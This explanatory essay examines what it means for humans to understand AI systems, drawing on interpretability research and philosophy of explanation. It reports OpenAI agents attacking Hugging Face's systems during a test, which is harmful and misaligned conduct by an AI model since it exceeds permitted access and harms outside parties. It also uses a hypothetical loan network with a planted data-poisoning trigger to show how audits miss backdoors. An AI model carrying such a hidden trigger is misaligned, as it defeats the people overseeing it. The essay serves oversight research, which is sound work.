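# What "understanding" means when people say humans will understand advanced AI

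## What is being claimed when people say humans will understand an AI

People who build, regulate or worry about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) often say that humans do, do not or one day will understand it. Developers use the word about their own products, and the European Union's AI Act uses it about the people who oversee high-risk systems. Understanding a system can mean knowing what it has done so far, predicting what it will do next, identifying its internal parts, explaining how those parts produce its behavior, or knowing what would happen if somebody altered it. A person may manage one of these and fail at another. The difference matters because people usually say that humans understand an AI system to support an oversight claim, which is the claim that people can notice, judge or correct what the system does. Whether an oversight claim holds depends on which kind of understanding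 people have.

A few remarks from September and October 2026 show how claims about understanding AI vary. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, their column for the news site Axios, that the makers of AI "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". They also quoted Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, who had written that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, claimed that researchers "can now understand most neurons" in large models. An essayist at Hyperdimensional, discussing Cammarata's claim, wrote of the same systems that "we only understand that they work".

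The last two writers do not contradict each other, because they use "understand" in different senses. Cammarata means that a person can look at one small part of a model and say what it responds to, which takes more than watching the model and seeing that it works. Altman's remark concerns the effects of AI rather than its workings, since somebody with a perfect diagram of a model might still have no idea what it will do to the price of legal advice. VandeHei and Allen mean whatever knowledge would give control, which they describe as knowing both how the AI thinks and what it is capable of.

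Even one careful writer can use "understand" in several senses. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, says that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model while its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". A few paragraphs later, it says that how capable the model is is hard to understand. Later still, the concern is that people cannot be sure how the model will act in situations unlike its training. A better account of the small mechanisms might help with either of these last two problems, or with neither.

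Whether the AI itself understands anything is a separate question. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues) reviews the large literature on it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sorts the disputants into people who freely say that language models understand, people who would speak only of statistics and matrix multiplication, and people who do not care as long as the outputs are good. Whether an AI understands anything does not settle whether humans understand it. Engineers, for example, thoroughly understand pocket calculators, even though calculators do not understand anything. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also distinguishes understanding *in* a model from understanding *with* it, as when a biologist uses a model to make sense of a disease. The subject here is human understanding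 *of* the AI.

### Why having all the numbers is not enough

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of numbers. Its unit is the neuron, which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, a constant *b* and a function *f*, the activation is

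*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*).

Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the output. A language model is a very large network of this kind, with a step at the start that turns text into numbers and a step at the end that turns numbers back into text.

Engineers choose how a network's layers are arranged, but training sets the weights, which start out random. Engineers feed in an example, measure how far the output is from the right one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeat this an enormous number of times. Pachocki calls the result "grown more than designed". When an ordinary program refuses a payment, somebody has typed a line that explains why, such as "if the balance is below zero, refuse the payment", but a trained network contains no such line.

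The developer of a network can have every number in it and still not understand it. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of a value of 0.42 at neuron 456, which means nothing to anybody. Biologists struggle to get information out of a living cell, whereas engineers, as the Hyperdimensional essay points out, have perfect information about a network and cannot yet do much with it. Queloz and Beckmann note that you can have a complete mathematical specification of one run of a model and be unable to tell from that alone whether the output came from a sound general procedure or a fragile shortcut. Demichelis borrows a story by Jorge Luis Borges about an empire whose cartographers drew a map at a scale of one to one, which later generations found useless. An explanation of a network likewise has to leave nearly everything out, and the skill is in choosing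 what to omit. Research that tries to explain a network from its internal numbers is called interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability when it looks for the causal steps.

### Five senses of the word

Most claims that humans understand an AI come down to one or more of the following.

1. Describing. Someone can give a behavioural description, a summary of what people have seen the system do, with no account of why.
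2. Predicting. Someone can say in advance what the system will do, including in cases nobody has tried. How accurately they can do so is their predictive power.
3. Labelling parts. Someone can attach a short correct label to an internal part, such as "this neuron responds to the names of ships". A part that allows this has legibility.
4. Explaining the mechanism. Someone can say which internal parts and steps produce a behaviour, such that changing them would change it. This is a mechanistic explanation.
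5. Knowing what would change under intervention. Someone can say beforehand what the system would do if a person altered a given input, weight, neuron or piece of training.

A correct explanation of an AI's mechanism brings some knowledge of what interventions will do, but people can know the effects of some interventions without being able to explain the mechanism. The Hyperdimensional essay describes developers who steer their models by trying things and watching what happens, with no real grasp of why a given attempt worked.

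Any of the five can concern a single output or the system as a whole. Demichelis, following earlier writers on explainable AI, calls these the local and the global approach. In the bank's case, the local approach looks at why the system refused this applicant, and the global approach looks at which factors matter in its loan decisions generally.

### A network that adds

A small network trained on addition shows how much these senses differ. Researchers usually give such a network numbers as strings of digits, the way a language model receives text, so it has to line up columns and carry. If it took in quantities instead, one neuron with both weights set to 1, and nothing else, could add them, and anyone who read the weights would see how. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports experiments on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained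 to add numbers with up to five digits. Every model reached 100% accuracy on sums of that size, and that figure is a good behavioural description of the models.

It can also be easy to predict a network's output while knowing almost nothing about the network. Anyone who remembers school arithmetic can correctly predict that the network will output 56,122 for 48,213 + 7,909. They only have to know addition and assume that the network adds. The researchers then tried longer numbers. With one way of encoding the positions of the digits, the best models got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. For those models, the same method of prediction goes from perfect on five-digit sums to almost always wrong on six-digit sums.

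The networks in one set of these experiments had 2 to 8 layers and a width of 64 to 1,024, which makes roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights by a common rule of thumb for transformers (twelve times the square of the width, per layer). A person with all the weights could read through them for a week and still be unable to say what the network will answer to 27 + 35. They could do all the multiplications, or have a computer do them, but that would be running the network rather than predicting what it will do, and they would have to run it again for the next sum.

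The collapse at six digits is not inevitable, which makes performance harder to predict. When the researchers encoded each digit's position relative to the other digits, the models could add longer numbers, though accuracy had dropped to 21.3% at twenty digits. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), no model succeeded at lengths beyond those in its training data. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on sums of up to 40 digits with a suitable encoding and data format. That result depended heavily on the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two networks with the same design and training data can therefore differ in their accuracy on long sums, even if both add short numbers without error.

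Suppose a researcher looks inside the network, finds a neuron whose activation is high exactly when the units column produces a carry, and labels it "carry from the units". The label is correct, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the neuron. For a mechanistic explanation, the researcher would have to show how the network lines up the digits, where it works out the carry, and how the carry reaches the tens column. A good explanation would also show why the network's sums go wrong at the sixth digit.

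Researchers can test the explanation by intervening on the neuron. If the neuron conveys the carry, setting its activation to zero should change the answer to 27 + 35 from 62 to 52. If the answer stays at 62, the researcher's label may still correctly describe when the neuron is active, but the explanation is wrong or incomplete. It is hard to tell which, because a second mechanism could also convey the carry, which would keep the answer at 62. Queloz and Beckmann report that in language models, several mechanisms may do the same job in parallel, with none of them indispensable.

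The adding network in *ALTA* (2024) was instead built from a known procedure. People wrote the procedure as a program, and a compiler translated it into the weights of a transformer, which needs *N* + 2 layers to add numbers of up to *N* digits. It scored 100% on samples of 1 to 50 digits. Its designers had reason to expect success at 50 digits before testing any, because they knew the procedure works for numbers of any length. Someone who had only seen the network add short numbers correctly would not have had that reason. Knowing a mechanism is useful in practice because it can support predictions about untested cases.

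### Who understands, and when

"Humans will understand it" also doesn't specify which humans. The researcher who found the carry neuron is much better placed to understand the network than a bookkeeper who uses it for invoices, and Demichelis observes that a model may be explainable but not to a particular community. Sometimes another AI does the understanding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test. VandeHei and Allen report that outside investigators later read the agents' written reasoning, but had so much of this and other evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". For that part of the evidence, the investigators relied on reports from AI agents they did not fully trust.

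People who understand what an AI will do before it acts can stop its release, and those who understand while it is acting can stop the act. Understanding gained afterwards is useful for inquiries and repairs. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought such late understanding was the main danger of machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that people can eventually comprehend the elements of any machine they build. But they may need longer than the machine takes to finish its task, perhaps years or generations longer, so that their criticism comes too late to matter. As a modest example, he cited checkers programs that could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener argued that an off switch does not solve the problem, because its owner must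 also know when to use it. He compared such an owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, took up the same worry by asking what a program would have to be like for a person to follow it. He used the phrase "human window" in the subtitle of Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, and *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) gives the fullest account of the story behind it. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed a program that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The program had no strategy and looked up the best move in a table of some four million positions. Two International Masters took the side with the queen, which wins with correct play, but repeatedly failed to beat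 it. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which every chess player learns not to do. The masters wanted to know the idea behind this, but Thompson could not tell them and the program contained no explanation. Anybody with a copy of the table could have predicted every move of the defence without being able to explain any of them.

A program that works everything out by searching ahead has the opposite fault. It can print its whole analysis, perhaps a hundred million positions, but no one can read it. Michie's human window is the range in between, where both memory and calculation stay on a human scale. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino restate it as the overlap between programs a person can understand and programs a person can carry out. The searching program meets only the first condition, because a person can understand its rules but cannot carry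 out the search, and the look-up table meets only the second.

Michie used the case of a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s. The Hoogovens company had put a computer in charge of its rollers and kept the human operators on as supervisors who could override it, so the mill formally had human oversight throughout. But the operators could not understand what the line did under computer control. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was running well. After they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when it was running badly.

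Michie and Johnston's remedy was to build programs out of human concepts from the start and accept some loss of performance. A programmer can do that, as can someone who compiles a network from a written procedure, but someone who trains a network doesn't choose its concepts. A large trained network seems to lie outside the window on both counts, because it has far too many steps to follow by hand and its individual numbers have no evident meaning.

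## How philosophers define understanding and its depth

Ken Thompson's chess table gave perfect predictions without explaining them. The leading mid-twentieth-century philosophical account of explanation could hardly accommodate such a case, because it treated explaining and predicting as the same kind of argument. A few simple counterexamples refuted that account, and later accounts of understanding are largely attempts to say what a person who predicts well may still lack.

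### Why prediction is not explanation

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed that we explain why an event happened, rather than only describe what happened, by deducing a description of it from general laws and particular facts, all of them true. Suppose a water pipe burst overnight. The pipe was full and sealed, the water in it froze, and freezing water expands with more force than such a pipe can withstand. It follows that the pipe burst. If a plumber had made the same deduction the afternoon before, it would have been a prediction. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, still gave deductive explanation and prediction this single structure, which philosophers call the covering-law model.

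Suchting (1967) separates two claims in this thesis, that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that any adequate predictive argument could serve as an explanation. A falling barometer is a counterexample to the second claim. It reliably predicts a storm but does not explain it, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both.

The flagpole makes the same trouble with a perfectly good law. When the sun stands at an angle *θ* above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length

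*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long, and the pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length. Anyone who measures the shadow and the angle can use the same law, and equally true facts, to deduce the pole's height, but nobody thinks the shadow's length explains why the pole is that tall.

The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a counterexample to the first claim. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, and most of them never do. A patient's syphilis explains his paresis, but his doctor could not have predicted that he would develop it. Engineers can be in the same position when they trace an AI system's rare failure to its cause and find that the same cause is usually harmless.

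Some philosophers still apply the covering-law model to neural networks. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez describes a version by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who hold that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. To explain why a network classified a picture as it did, they would list every weight, the architecture, the input values and the rule that the most probable class wins, and deduce the classification from these. Páez objects that such a list contains no laws, because Hempel required laws to be general and the weights are particular facts about one network. He also objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, but this objection is weak, since developers have every weight. His first objection is better, though a simpler one is that working through all the weights is just running the network, as it was with the adding network, and doesn't tell anybody why the network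 produced that output.

### Understanding one output and understanding a system

Philosophers of Hempel's generation mostly treated understanding as the feeling of having grasped something and left it to psychologists. That feeling is an unreliable guide to whether someone has grasped it. Philosophers who returned to the subject distinguish two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why means grasping why one particular thing happened, such as why an AI produced a single output. Objectual understanding means grasping a whole subject or system and how its parts depend on one another. The philosopher Stephen Grimm gives the example of understanding the New York subway.

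Understanding is not the same as knowing a correct answer. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, describes a student who can say that the climate is warming because of carbon dioxide but knows nothing of the greenhouse effect. She knows the cause but does not understand why it has that effect. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, imagines asking someone in a similar position what would happen to temperatures if all human activity ceased, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. To answer, that person would need some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Following Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale, so nobody can understand one decision of an AI model without some understanding of the model.

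A person can understand one of a model's decisions without understanding the whole model. Somebody who knows that a bank's system refuses every applicant who earns less than £20,000 can understand a refusal on that ground while knowing nothing about how the system treats other applicants.

### Four tests of understanding

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses Ana a loan, mainly because her debts are high for her income. Somebody has also tampered with the training data, so the network approves any application that names "Marigold Holdings" as the employer, whatever the applicant owes. The bank doesn't know this and asks an auditor whether she understands why the network refused Ana.

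The philosopher Alison Hills would look at what the auditor can do. On her account, understanding why something happened consists in a kind of intellectual control over the reason for it, which shows in six abilities. Applied to Ana's refusal, they are:

1. following somebody else's explanation of the refusal;
2. giving the explanation in one's own words;
3. concluding, from the facts about debt and income, that the network would refuse;
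4. drawing the right conclusion when the facts are similar but not the same;
5. giving the right reason when told of the refusal;
6. giving the right reason for a similar decision.

Someone who has memorised the sentence "her debts were too high" might manage the fifth ability, giving the right explanation, but fail the fourth and sixth, which require reasoning about similar cases. Hills can therefore explain what the climate student lacks.

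By de Regt's criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will strike the walls harder and more often. By contrast, de Regt and Dennis Dieks would not call an oracle a scientific theory if its predictions were always right but it gave nobody any sense of how they came about. Whether a theory meets de Regt's criterion depends on people's training and period. Páez reports de Regt's point that in the seventeenth century only a mechanics of bodies pushing one another seemed intelligible, whereas in the eighteenth Newton's action at a distance became the standard.

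James Woodward's 2003 account starts with causes. An explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, where the differences come from interventions. An intervention on one thing is a change made to it from outside that can affect a second thing only through the first. This deals with both old counterexamples. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't bring a storm, and stretching the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole's height, though lengthening the pole does lengthen the shadow. To explain Ana's refusal, the auditor should be able to say what the network would have done if Ana had owed half as much.

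Kareem Khalifa replies to all such lists of abilities that understanding is only knowledge of explanations. In his view, the abilities come with that knowledge, and de Regt's student lacks understanding only because she knows so little of the explanation. People understand an event better the more they know about what it depended on, and the more their knowledge comes from doing what scientists do, which is to compare plausible explanations and believe the one the evidence favours. An examiner who follows Khalifa would therefore ask the auditor which other explanations of the refusal she had considered and how she had ruled them out.

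The auditor can pass Hills's test without knowing about the Marigold trigger. The test requires abilities concerning this refusal and similar ones, and only someone who already suspects the employer field would think to include it when considering similar cases. De Regt's criterion is even easier to meet. The auditor can see without calculation that more debt makes refusal more likely, which is characteristic of the network. Whoever planted the trigger made its effect uncharacteristic, so the auditor can meet the criterion without knowing about it.

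Woodward's test can expose her ignorance. If asked "What if Ana had named a different employer?", the auditor would wrongly answer that it makes no difference. But somebody has to ask about that particular employer, among endless possible questions. Khalifa's standard has a similar gap. Complete knowledge of what the refusal depended on would include the absence of the word "Marigold", but Khalifa rightly allows that people can understand with much less, since otherwise nobody would understand anything. An auditor who has carefully ruled out age, postcode and income as the main reason has done good work but still doesn't know about the trigger.

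### Explanatory depth

Correct explanations can differ in depth. Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward proposed in 2003 that one explanation is deeper than another when the generalisation it relies on still holds under a wider range of interventions, or changes in conditions.

Gases give a clean example. The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas through a constant *R*, and the van der Waals equation adds two terms, one for the attraction between molecules (*a*) and one for the space they take up (*b*):

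*PV* = *nRT*

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both give a pressure of about 1 bar. If the gas is compressed into half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40, which is much closer to the actual pressure. The van der Waals equation therefore supports a deeper explanation, because it stays fairly accurate under a compression that makes the ideal gas law inaccurate.

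The same comparison applies to the adding network from the previous section. Two people explain why it answered 62 to 27 + 35. One says that the network adds whatever numbers it receives. The other says that it adds column by column and carries, and that it finds the columns with position codes it has learned only for the first five places. Suppose the second explanation is true. The first correctly predicts the network's answers when the digits change, as long as neither number has more than five digits. The second also covers longer numbers, because it implies that the network will add six-digit numbers incorrectly. If it also identifies the neuron that conveys the carry, it covers what happens when a researcher sets that neuron to zero. The second explanation is therefore deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's definition.

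They mean changes to the system in question, not the number of other systems a statement applies to. "Transformers often fail on sums longer than those in their training data" is true of many networks, but it gives little help in identifying what would change a particular one.

One explanation is clearly deeper than another when its range contains the other's, as in both examples. When each covers changes that the other misses, the definition alone doesn't settle which is deeper. The auditor could have an explanation of the loan network that holds for every change in income, debt, age and postcode but fails for one entry in the employer field. A crude rule about only that field would catch the fraud, though it covers very few changes. To support a claim about oversight, people therefore need to know which changes an explanation covers, as well as how deep it is.

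### Whether a false explanation can give understanding

Nearly every useful explanation of a large network will be a simplification, and so false in some respects. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation can provide understanding. On a factive account, understanding requires truth. In the usual example, from Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why the house burned down, even if his explanation is coherent.

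Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to deny that the engineer understands the collapse. The example shows less than Páez wants, because the engineer's explanation, that a certain joint gave way under a certain load, may be true, and Newton's errors are far too small to matter at the scale of a bridge. Moderate factivists can accept the case because they require only the central claims to be true.

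Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that some falsehoods, which she calls felicitous, are a permanent part of scientific understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract each other, although no such molecules exist. This falsehood helps because it brings out a pattern that a full description would obscure. Such a model is "true enough" if its inaccuracies don't matter for the purpose at hand. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which gets the distances between stations wrong so that passengers can see the connections. The map would be useless if it got the connections wrong as well.

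Factivists have a good reply, which can draw on Michael Strevens. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero is telling colleagues that attraction makes hardly any difference in this case, which is true. The physicist understands the gas through the truths that can be inferred from the model, and nobody has to believe the false parts. Elgin and her opponents agree that the physicist understands the gas, but disagree about whether any of that understanding is due to the falsehood.

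These views differ in practice over simplified explanations of an AI model. Suppose a bank officer tells Ana that the network adds points for income, subtracts points for debt and refuses anyone whose total is too low. The network's actual calculation is more complicated. A strict factivist would say that Ana doesn't understand her refusal if she explains it by the points. A moderate factivist would ask whether the central claim, that her debts made the difference, is true of the network. For Elgin, the explanation may be true enough for Ana, who wants to know whether to pay off a debt before applying again, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether anyone can cheat the network. All three would agree that the explanation is inadequate for Ana if her debts made no difference.

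Under any of these positions, the bank still has to make the comparison with the network itself. A factivist has to check that the central claims are true, and a follower of Elgin has to check that the errors are harmless for the purpose. The error in the auditor's case is the omission of the trigger, and she cannot judge that omission harmless until she knows the trigger exists.

### Are explanations of AI models mere rationalisations?

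Many methods of explaining an AI model build a second, simpler model of it. A well-known one is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain Ana's refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of her application, some with a slightly higher income and others with a slightly lower debt, and records the network's decision on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those decisions, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The explanation lists the features with the largest weights. For a picture, LIME makes the altered copies by greying out patches.

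Critics object that using one model to explain another produces a rationalisation, a plausible story told after the event. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", and states the objection in its strongest form. The explaining model computes a different function from the original and does not match all of its outputs. A model with both faults probably gives no significant understanding of the original, so the critics conclude that explanations of this kind give none.

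Fleisher grants the first two premises. A simple model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. He rejects the third, because idealised scientific models have the same two faults and still give understanding. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by treating the sharing as a repeated game between two players. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and it helps because it removes everything except the long-run benefit of returning favours.

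He finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. It simplifies, it flags features that make no important difference by setting them to zero, and it directs attention to the pattern people care about. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. Although it did not work by adding up weighted patches, the developers could still learn from LIME's explanation that the classifier would fail on other pictures.

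The reply succeeds against the claim that such methods *cannot* give understanding, but it's much less convincing as a defence of how people use them. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down and that molecules do attract each other, so the law's zero for attraction doesn't mislead them. A loan applicant who sees "employer: 0" has no reason to take it as a deliberate falsehood, and will naturally think the network ignores the employer. Páez quotes a warning from Mittelstadt and colleagues that a local approximation can mislead anyone who does not understand its limits.

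Fleisher concedes that LIME may represent a feature as unimportant when a large enough change to it would alter the output. He defends this by saying that small changes are the ones applicants can make. That is sensible advice for Ana, but it doesn't help the auditor, because the trigger has no influence on the fitted sum unless one of LIME's altered copies happens to name Marigold Holdings. Fleisher also acknowledges that different methods often pick out different features for the same decision, and that people can deliberately fool some of them. He treats these as problems for a young field to solve.

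Páez is less satisfied with local methods. He argues that changing inputs and watching outputs gives people only a functional understanding, like that of someone who knows that an alarm clock rings at the hour she set but not that a closing circuit makes it ring. They can't tell whether the pattern will hold when the data change. He prefers a simplified model of the whole network, such as a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and lets a person follow the branches not taken. In his later chapter, Páez borrows Elgin's phrase and asks that such a model be "causal enough" for the people who will use it.

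But developers usually fit a tree of this kind to the network's outputs, as LIME does with its weighted sum, so the tree contains no more information about the network's mechanism than those outputs do. The tree is still useful because it covers more of the network's behaviour than the weighted sum does and makes that behaviour easier to reason about. If none of the applications used to fit the tree mentioned Marigold, the tree will have no branch for it, and may still agree with the network on all of those applications.

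### Understanding as a set of abilities

Researchers who design explanations also need to find out whether anybody has understood them. An account of understanding based on abilities is appealing for this purpose because people can test abilities. In his later chapter, Páez defines understanding a system as being able to use what one knows about it successfully. A more detailed version, made for explainable AI, sorts the abilities into six groups: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is acceptable, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing such a system.

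Different people need different abilities from the list. A manager who uses an AI system to rank job applicants must at least recognise that "10" means tenth place. A rejected applicant may need to assess whether the decision was discriminatory, and a developer who has to correct an unfair system must be able to intervene on it. The abilities are listed roughly from least to most demanding, but a person can have a later one without an earlier one. For example, an engineer may be able to explain how a medical system reached a diagnosis but not to assess whether the diagnosis is reasonable.

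One objection is that a person can have either understanding or the relevant abilities without the other. A paralysed engineer may understand a machine that she can't adjust, and a student can recite an explanation that means nothing to him. Defenders reply that reciting isn't explaining, and that an examiner can detect it by asking the student to rephrase the explanation or apply it to new cases. This is fair, but the test then depends heavily on which cases the examiner chooses. The auditor could predict a thousand ordinary decisions correctly, change Ana's result by lowering her debts on the form, and explain both well. She might even be able to design a sound loan system from scratch. That would take an impressive command of lending, but she could do all this without knowing that this network contains something a sound design would leave out.

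### Chirimuuta's trade-off between prediction and understanding

Simple explanations that miss things can be made more accurate, but Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that in some fields the models that predict best give the least understanding. Her cases come from research in which scientists use models, including neural networks, to work out what brain cells are computing.

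One case concerns devices that read signals from the motor cortex, the region that governs movement, and use them to steer a robotic arm. The earliest method assumed that each cell has a favourite direction and fires less as the intended movement turns away from it. If *θ* is the intended direction and *θ*ᵢ the favourite direction of cell *i*, its firing rate is

*r*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ cos(*θ* − *θ*ᵢ),

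where *b*ᵢ and *k*ᵢ are constants for that cell. To decode a movement, the method draws an arrow for each cell in its favourite direction, makes the arrow longer the faster the cell fires, and adds the arrows up. If the "down" cells fire strongly and the "left" cells moderately, anybody can see that the arm will move down and a little to the left. The method also assumes that the favourite directions are evenly spread, which is false, as is the cosine rule. It nevertheless worked well enough for researchers to use it, or methods much like it, for nearly three decades.

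Later researchers trained recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs, to do the same job. These were faster and more accurate, and were less affected by day-to-day changes in the signals. But their builders could not say, even roughly, how the firing of the cells related to the movement. Models of vision changed in a similar way. Simple ones predicted how cells respond to dots and bars of light but failed on natural scenes. A network trained on recordings from a retina exposed to something like television static then predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

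Chirimuuta applies de Regt's criterion and finds that scientists could anticipate the simple models' predictions without calculating them, but cannot do so with the networks. She expects the gap to persist even if researchers recover the exact function a network has learned, because that function would have far too many non-linear terms for anyone to take in. She limits the claim to cases where scientists want to predict a very complicated system outside controlled conditions. Addition is not such a case, and the adding network that people compiled from a written procedure is both accurate and easy to understand. She also argues that if the less accurate models give more understanding, understanding cannot be a matter of having true beliefs.

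A factivist need not accept this. The simple models may give understanding only where they are roughly right, in which case their failure on natural scenes would also be a failure of understanding. The trade-off also depends on de Regt's test. By Woodward's test, the networks do better than the simple models in one respect, because they correctly predict how a cell would have responded to many more stimuli. Chirimuuta acknowledges this but replies that the networks still leave scientists unable to explain why the brain computes this function rather than another. That is a real limitation, but it means that prediction trades off against only some kinds of understanding.

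Her networks are instruments for studying the brain. When people want to understand a network itself, the network becomes the thing to be modeled, and the auditor has two poor options. A model of the loan network simple enough for her to grasp at a glance will probably leave out the Marigold trigger, because the trigger affects so few applications. A second network, trained to copy the loan network on enough applications of every kind, might reproduce the trigger exactly, but in weights that she cannot read.

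## What testing behaviour can and cannot show

The auditor could also study the loan network's behaviour without examining its weights. She could send it thousands of applications, record its decisions and use the pattern to predict the next ones. People rely on this kind of knowledge to deal with most things, including each other, and it can be very useful even when nobody can follow how a system works.

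### Predicting a system from its goals

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the machine will do from its present physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance relies on what each part is for, just as a person can expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as an agent with information and goals, and asks what the most rational move would be.

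The physical stance is the only one that can predict breakdowns, but tracing every current through a chess computer would be hopeless in practice. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent could still predict the computer's moves fairly well by looking for the best move and assuming the computer would find it too. The same method works on animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anybody can predict which way it will go without studying mouse brains.

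Dennett claims only that people predict the computer well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, not that it really has them. The same approach suits large neural networks. Taking the physical stance towards one amounts to running it, and the design stance is of little use when training, rather than an engineer, has set the weights. Dennett expected the intentional stance to work wherever people have reason to think a system is well suited to its goals, and he gave natural selection as one such reason. Training is arguably another, since it adjusts a network until the network does well at whatever its developers reward.

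*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that only the intentional stance adequately explains and predicts language models, because in practice nobody can distinguish their outputs from a person's. The conclusion may be right, but the reason is weak, because a system can write like a person and still fail in ways no person would, as the adding networks did at the sixth digit.

Dennett himself called intentional predictions "precarious". They go wrong when people misjudge the system's goals or information, when several moves are equally reasonable, or when the design has a flaw. The Marigold trigger is such a flaw. Someone who treats the loan network as an agent that wants to avoid bad debts will predict nearly all of its decisions, but cannot discover the Marigold Holdings trigger by reasoning about what such an agent would do.

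### Measured abilities and stable characters

Predicting what a system will do requires knowing its abilities as well as its goals. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question demands. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

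The researchers trained a statistical program on the demand levels to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. Its score was the probability that it would give a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it had not seen. For o1, the most capable of the 15 models, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That is useful, but always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right about 71% of the time on the full set of questions. All the models tested are much weaker than those of 2026.

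Zhou and colleagues somewhat overstate what their method does when they describe it as giving causal explanations as well as predictions. They define an ability by the model's success rate at each level of demand, so saying that a model failed because it lacked the ability is close to saying that it usually fails such questions. The profile can be used to answer some of Woodward's what-if questions, because it predicts that the model would succeed if the question were easier in the right respect, but it doesn't show what to change inside the model.

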